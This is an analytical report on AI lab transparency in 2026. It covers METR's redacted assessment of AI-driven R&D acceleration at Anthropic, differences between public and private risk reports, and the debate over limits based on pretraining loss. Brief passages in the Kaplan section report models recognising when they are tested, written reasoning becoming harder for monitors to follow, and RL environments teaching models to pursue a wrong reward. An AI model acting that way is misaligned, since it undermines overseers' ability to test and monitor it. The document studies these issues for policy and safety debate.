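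Labs have sometimes held back without a competitor clause requiring it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, where its framework calls for a halt until suitable safeguards exist. OpenAI said that its new security work had come at great cost and delayed its research. But it released Astra a few weeks later, so the episode shows only that a leading lab can tolerate a short pause.

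On 30 November Anthropic went further in one respect, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in releases does not by itself stop a lab from training models or using them internally. It also leaves competitors with no new product to test, so they must rely more on rumours, recruits and the lab's announcements to judge how far ahead the lab is.

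## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of the independent non-profit evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal records to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). Rivals and officials mostly have to judge Anthropic from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

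### What METR could see

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and analysed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The list also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented".

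Accounts differ on whether METR examined unreleased models directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR did not have "unrestricted access" to them, which could mean that it had some. METR's list includes benchmark scores for internal models but not use of the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR neither requested nor received access to try them. METR therefore analysed Anthropic's test results for these models instead of running its own tests, so its estimate depends on Anthropic having tested them properly.

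The records still contained facts that nobody could learn from product launches, such as the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees. METR could use these dates to place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it sold. Outsiders had no such date for the Claude models behind the 2026 mathematics results.

METR takes no payment for evaluations and relies on donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press). AI companies do give it access and free tokens, which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. For this assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR probably depends on the labs more for access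 than for money, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

On 15 October, two weeks before the project ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and office space. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

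Brinsa reports that the "employee-like" access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text.

### What METR concluded

Most of the METR staff on the project judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the earlier rate. The earlier rate was the average between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised the team. METR was unsure how far the gains extended to broader work, such as deciding which research question to pursue.

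METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the other causes were harder to separate. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, so full disclosure would not have settled it either.

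Staff estimates of their own productivity were much higher. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right, overall progress might only be twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work of developing a model 12 times faster and leaves the rest, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half.

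METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon.

These findings surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised by this reaction, and points out that about six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the safety document for its model Opus 5.5. The outsiders had underestimated how fast the work was going, which is the opposite of the mistake made in the missile gap.

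### How the figure of 1.9 is computed

The main published evidence is a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has an internal version called the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rise almost as much in one year as they previously did in two.

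Both indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In the two-parameter form that Epoch AI uses in its study of acceleration, the chance that a model succeeds is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply success rises with ability. A model doesn't need to take every test, because the method can place it on the common scale from any subset of them. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal and public data, so a score on one index is not directly comparable with a score on the other.

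The next step is to plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines, one for the earlier period and one for the later. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's. If scores rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

The confidence interval covers few of the choices that affect this number. It allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Epoch AI tests the effect of that choice in its own work by preparing its data in four ways. One keeps only models that beat all previous releases, and another keeps the main numbered releases from three labs. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic document gave a ratio of about 1.7, and that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, he says, one could still argue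 that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely.

The scale itself is also uncertain, because test results do not fully determine how far apart two difficult tasks are. If a different scale shrank every gap above the October 2025 level by a third, the models would stay in the same order but the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This range extends beyond the confidence interval at both ends, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

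The problem gets worse as models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, as they increasingly do at Anthropic. With a = 1 in the formula, a model succeeds 95% of the time when its ability exceeds a task's difficulty by three units, and 98% of the time when the gap is four units. That extra unit of ability raises the success rate by only three percentage points, so a few faulty questions can noticeably shift the ability estimate.

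The ratio also depends on the earlier slope. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, the ratio would overstate the later speedup. In the example above, an earlier rate of 13 points a year would reduce the ratio to about 1.5. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 rather than 1.9. It offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is an overestimate. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would give less reason to prefer 1.4.

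The choice of starting date probably has the opposite effect. Epoch AI found that the best public scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, close to the start of METR's baseline period. By that measure, METR was comparing Anthropic's recent progress with a period when the industry was already progressing quickly. Multiplying the two accelerations would be a mistake, though, because they come from different indexes and sets of models.

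METR based its judgement that progress had roughly doubled on both the AECI and evidence it could not publish. Readers cannot tell whether that evidence is stronger than the index.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Two days after METR started work, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models, covering February to July 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explained that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI.

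METR also received the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, which was 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe the result as about two than as less than two.

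The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it didn't say that the estimate was close to 2 or that the true figure could easily be higher. In the terms of the missile estimates, Anthropic gave the public a central judgement without the range. A reader could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5.

The omission mattered because a dramatic acceleration from automated research is one of the triggers in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the main assessment and Anthropic's policy. She wrote, in a passage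 Mowshowitz quotes, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed. Even if she is right, Anthropic's duty to delay would depend on what it knew about its rivals.

Anthropic's factor compares its research with and without AI, while METR's compares recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. As a rough conversion, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without this extra help would be 1.2, so AI would be multiplying progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1. The true factor would be somewhat higher, because AI already helped a little before October 2025. METR's central figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's public wording, but they do not rule out a doubling.

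METR (2026) had also concluded in May that Anthropic's previous risk report, in its original February version, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the claim because by then it had other evidence about the model, Claude Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

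That kind of check is unavailable for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's own tests had also become less useful by August. A commentary on the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because models had reached the limits of its best task-based tests. As those tests become less informative, the case for low risk depends more on internal records that the public can't see.

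The delay widened the gap in knowledge. Anthropic's models as of 15 July might have crossed the warning threshold, but the public didn't learn this until 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it could have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

### What Anthropic measured about itself

Anthropic published its own figures while METR was still working on its assessment. Amodei called on AI companies to slow the pace of improvement on 12 September, and five days later Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The three measurements cover how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

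The figure that attracted most attention was that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is a share of the work, whereas METR's 80% is a share of the acceleration, so the two figures do not conflict. AI can lead a quarter of the tasks and still cause most of the speed-up, for example by helping with tasks that people lead. It can also lead many routine tasks without contributing much to the parts of training that matter most.

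Unlike the AECI ratio, the 26% figure could be measured repeatedly to show how the work was changing before the next model's benchmark results were available. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the early gains may have come from the tasks that were easiest to hand over, in which case the trend would slow.

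The oversight measurement covers how closely a lab reviews its agents' actions, which an outsider could not infer from METR's estimate of speed. Two labs could progress at the same rate while one reviewed those actions carefully and the other barely looked at them.

Knowing how a lab allocates its compute would help outsiders judge whether its spending on safety keeps up with spending on capabilities. Anthropic said that independent evaluators would monitor key metrics such as these three. METR had planned to check how the company split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny notes that the assessment does not verify the allocation. The public therefore still had only Anthropic's account of it.

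### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both November documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The main assessment includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The items it could not describe publicly include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

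According to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind this finding, so a reader who suspects that a shortage of compute or good ideas will soon slow progress cannot see why METR disagrees. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

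By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published two weeks earlier, even though the terms let the company veto publication altogether. That review used only the internal version of the August risk report, while the November team saw training data and forecasts that Anthropic had more reason to protect. Deeper access can therefore give evaluators a stronger basis for their opinion while leaving the public less able to check it.

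Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them on X, arguing that the missing information had commercial value and could help competitors speed up their own work. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers now had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

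McCandlish's argument has some merit. A rival that learned which research methods had produced the largest gains could copy them, and faster rivals would also make it harder for any lab to slow down. The published assessment leaves out such methods but shows roughly how fast Anthropic is moving. It also includes scores for internal models, in a chart that Mowshowitz reproduces. OpenAI or Google can therefore learn something about Anthropic's position, and that alone may encourage them to speed up.

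The arrangement's weakness is that Anthropic decided for itself what would help a rival. Commercial and safety reasons favoured the same decision in this case, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR saw the withheld passages and could have objected publicly if it thought Anthropic was hiding bad news, which is a real safeguard. But METR could not give details, and a harsh objection might have led Anthropic to deny it access next time. Other groups cannot repeat an analysis without the data. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

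Some people have suggested giving the evidence to legislators instead. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the company on 27 November about METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information.

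White gave the same reason that Anthropic had given METR. It is less convincing when applied to a parliamentary committee, which does not train AI models, though a committee could leak what it received and might lack the expertise to interpret it. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

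## OpenAI and Anthropic publish their pretraining curves

Within a month of METR's redacted assessment, OpenAI and then Anthropic itself published the pretraining loss of their successive models, including some unreleased ones. Labs usually guard this measurement closely.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published first. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the scores of models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki conceded that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and included Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI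 development.

### How log-perplexity works

Both companies report loss as log-perplexity. To calculate it, a lab takes text that the pretrained model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token before reading it. The score is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N,

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position i.

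Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a 46% chance would get the same score.

Small differences in score add up over a long text. OpenAI's latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 47% and 48% per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the unreleased model would give the exact text a probability about four trillion times higher.

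Pachocki prefers this measure because he sees pretraining as training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space, because it can give likely tokens short codes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, had already found a linear relationship between how well models compress text and how capable they are. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that log-perplexity measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but he too finds it fascinating how well the score still tracks what people see models do.

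### The break in OpenAI's curve

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in between must therefore have come after pretraining, mainly from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

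METR measured the change two days after OpenAI published. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the scores, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fall along the fitted line between February and mid-November would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

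The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually cuts a text into fewer tokens, so the same quality of prediction gives a higher average loss per token. If it used 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would be equal to 0.96 on the newer scale. OpenAI's progress before 2026 would then have been better than it looks, and the break less sharp. But this would not explain the steep fall since GPT-5.3 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

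Anthropic's curve provides a partial check, because it comes from different models and a different measurement. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 ("heart of the machine"), gives the fullest account of the numbers. Claude 1 scored 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.279 in February 2025, and Opus 5.5 0.243 in September 2026. The score fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two models and 0.023 a year between the last two. Anthropic's unreleased models improved faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year. Anthropic's pretraining progress has therefore sped up too, though apparently by much less than seven times, and three months is a short period from which to calculate a yearly rate.

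A break in the loss trend also does not necessarily mean an equal break in what models can do. 机器之心 reports that METR put the acceleration in OpenAI's loss at roughly 4 to 10 times, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason METR offered on 5 December, which is that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. Log-perplexity tests one prediction at a time, whereas many benchmarks let a model write out a long chain of reasoning. A model could therefore improve greatly at single predictions without gaining as much from long reasoning. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had gone through less review than its usual research.

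### Why the two curves have different scales

OpenAI's scores run from about 0.99 down to 0.732, and Anthropic's from 0.313 down to 0.225. The two sets can't be compared directly, because that would make Claude 1, from 2023, far better than anything OpenAI has ever trained, which is absurd.

One reason not to compare the two labs' curves is that they must have been measured on different text. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, and Anthropic does not have that code. A repetitive configuration file is much easier to predict than a poem, so it will produce a lower loss. A test on code also favours a lab that put more code into its training data. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia et al., 2023) criticises the common practice of reporting one perplexity figure for a mixed body of text, and introduces a benchmark that measures models on 546 separate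 domains instead.

The tokenizer also affects the loss. Suppose a model gives the word "unbelievable" a 50% chance of coming next. If the tokenizer treats the word as one token, the loss on that token is 0.69. If the tokenizer splits it into "un", "believ" and "able", the model might give these pieces chances of 62.5%, 80% and 100%. These still multiply to 50%, so the model predicts the word equally well, but the average loss per token is now 0.23.

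The same thing happens over a longer passage. If a model's total loss on a passage of 5,000 characters is 900, its log-perplexity is 0.75 with a tokenizer that produces 1,200 tokens and 0.60 with one that produces 1,500. A rule against training models below 0.70 would allow the model in the first case and forbid it in the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, because the result is 0.18 with either tokenizer.

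*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, pointed out that a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they were, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokens was not hard. Davidmanheim answered that someone who wants a common rule should not leave it to the other side to explain why the rule is unfair.

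Even after adjusting for tokens, the two labs' curves would still be based on different test text. A fair comparison would need a text that neither lab had trained on, and the labs could not publish it, because it might then end up in their training data. An outside evaluator could hold the text and run the test inside each lab.

### What loss leaves out

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. The table compares the loss that each developer reported with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column gives scores on Epoch AI's public index as an outside check.

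| Model | Developer's reported loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3–129.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the range for GPT-4o covers three versions.

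The three Claude models gained more than ten points with no change in loss. OpenAI's o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it on capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The result does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, since o3 also leads by almost ten points on Epoch AI's index, and the two models' uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

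These examples make loss look especially uninformative because they come from a period when reinforcement learning was new and OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled. Both have been improving in 2026, and lower loss has usually gone with higher scores. An exception is Anthropic's unreleased August model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, released in September (0.238 against 0.243), but also a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

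### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki published the curve to support a proposal. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but says he does not know what they will be. OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki also expects that by then the main methods for auditing models will work less well, and models will be better at noticing when someone is testing or training them.

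He asks developers to agree on shared norms for evaluating such models, and to try to find flaws in each model's safety case, before they first use it. He also asks them to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to commit not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

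The first such limit might apply soon. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at METR's estimated rate from the unreleased model's 0.732, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, in early February 2027, and 0.68 in about four, in late March. Pachocki did not say that the first limit should be between 0.68 and 0.70, but a limit far below that range would allow the models that worry him.

Loss has several advantages for this purpose. A single number covers a broad range of ability, and it remains informative after models reach full marks on ordinary benchmarks. A lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, a stage Pachocki regards as potentially risky. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, similarly argued that perplexity may not be exactly the right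 measure but is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called loss a natural metric for limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. He first objects that a limit on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, as the scores of o3 and GPT-4.5 show. Pachocki partly anticipated this by also proposing "other measurements", so the objection is decisive only against a limit on loss alone.

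Kaplan's second objection is that labs could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Labs normally make smaller training adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A lab near the limit could change that schedule and recover the lost ability later through reinforcement learning. It could also add other goals to pretraining, switch to a type of model that does not produce a standard loss, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of its training data. This could happen even if the lab did not intend to cheat, because it would have no reason to choose methods that gave a low loss.

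By contrast, a lab that wanted a low capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and Kaplan thinks auditors could catch the lie more easily. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also thinks loss is easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim agrees that a lab could deliberately manipulate its loss on a known test, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game. An evaluator who could see the training code would probably notice deliberate manipulation, but might struggle to tell an evasive change from an ordinary research decision.

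The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI development more dangerous. Labs would have a reason to train smaller pretrained models with much more intense reinforcement learning, or even to move ordinary text prediction into that stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks and rewards on which models train. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intense training can teach the model to pursue the reward. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment problems to faulty environments.

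He supports this with results from four models that went through later training at about the same time. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its low score.

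There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan acknowledges this but replies that better pretraining would also improve the models that monitor others. Whether a limit on loss would make models safer overall depends on which effect is larger, and neither company has measured that.

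Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on pretraining loss could slow progress. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed level of perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that frontier gained 20 points a year, the limit would still allow gains of about 10. The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other training data. He infers that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress if the result applied to the leading labs, which he considers far from certain. Labs that could not lower their pretraining loss any further would probably put more effort into the remaining methods and progress faster than the estimate suggests.

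### Other ways to set the pace

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement: a model's capability after all its training, such as an index score; whether it can evade monitoring; and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how far people remain involved. Anthropic had already published versions of the third in September. He also wants embedded evaluators to test the strongest unreleased models, and labs to wait some days after finishing a new model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

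An index has its own weaknesses, as METR found at Anthropic. A lab also cannot use it to measure a model's final abilities until after the reinforcement learning that Pachocki wants to control. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, so a common limit on that index would probably restrict Anthropic first. These scores give no reason to suspect that Kaplan chose the measure to suit Anthropic.

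In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, Andrew O'Shei (2026) argues against using loss as a threshold because skill at compressing text does not correlate cleanly with autonomy or the misuse of tools. He would instead have labs test models in isolated environments to see which tasks they complete and whether they stay within their access limits.

Stein-Perlman objects to limiting models by any measure, because researchers could keep discovering better training methods while a limit holds, and the lab could use all of them at once when it ends. Kaplan makes the same point, according to Lorica. Stein-Perlman adds that if China stole these methods, the United States would probably abandon its restraint. He prefers limits on compute and, as a second choice, delays before labs deploy new models. He also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that crossing a limit is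 safe. Without it, labs might never reach Pachocki's milestones and would face pressure to declare success anyway.

Of these proposals, the waiting period and the compute limits require the least agreement about how capable a model is. But Kaplan says that the compute used in a single training run has become a poor guide to capability, so a compute limit would have to cover all of a lab's research.

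### What the labs learned about each other

OpenAI revealed that it had an unreleased model with a loss 0.029 below that of its best product, and that its pretraining was improving faster than at any time since GPT-3.5. Anthropic revealed more, as its charts include three unreleased models, each with an index score as well as a loss.

| Anthropic model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
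| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally. It scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, a larger gain than from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The unreleased September model also scored higher than Fable 5.2. These figures are the first numerical support for what employees had told Axios about the gap between internal and public models, although an index score does not measure how hard a model is to control.

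OpenAI can now see that Anthropic's best internal model scores about ten points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's index. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Anthropic cannot make the reverse comparison, because it has no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model and cannot convert a loss of 0.732 on private code into one. Each company therefore knows that its rival has a better model than it has released, but only OpenAI has a figure for how much better.

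Anthropic has a duty to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead. The published curves could affect that duty, because the steep fall in OpenAI's loss makes such a lead harder to establish. As in the race models, whether the two labs will now race harder depends on how much they think a small lead is worth.

Neither company explained what training data, model designs or methods had lowered its loss, so rivals learn from the charts roughly where a competitor stands but not how to catch up. They also learn that pretraining can still bring large gains, which is useful to anyone deciding how to use next year's computing power.

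The episode also casts doubt on Anthropic's reasons for the redactions in November. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's assessment contains the equivalent loss figures for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic published in December what it had treated a month earlier as too useful to competitors. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!", and Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and Google to follow, which Anthropic did 12 days later.

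Google could see both rivals' curves without revealing anything itself. 机器之心 reports that people were still calling on Google to publish its curve after Kaplan's post appeared. A lab that stays silent like this benefits from the others' openness, and common limits would be hard to apply to it.

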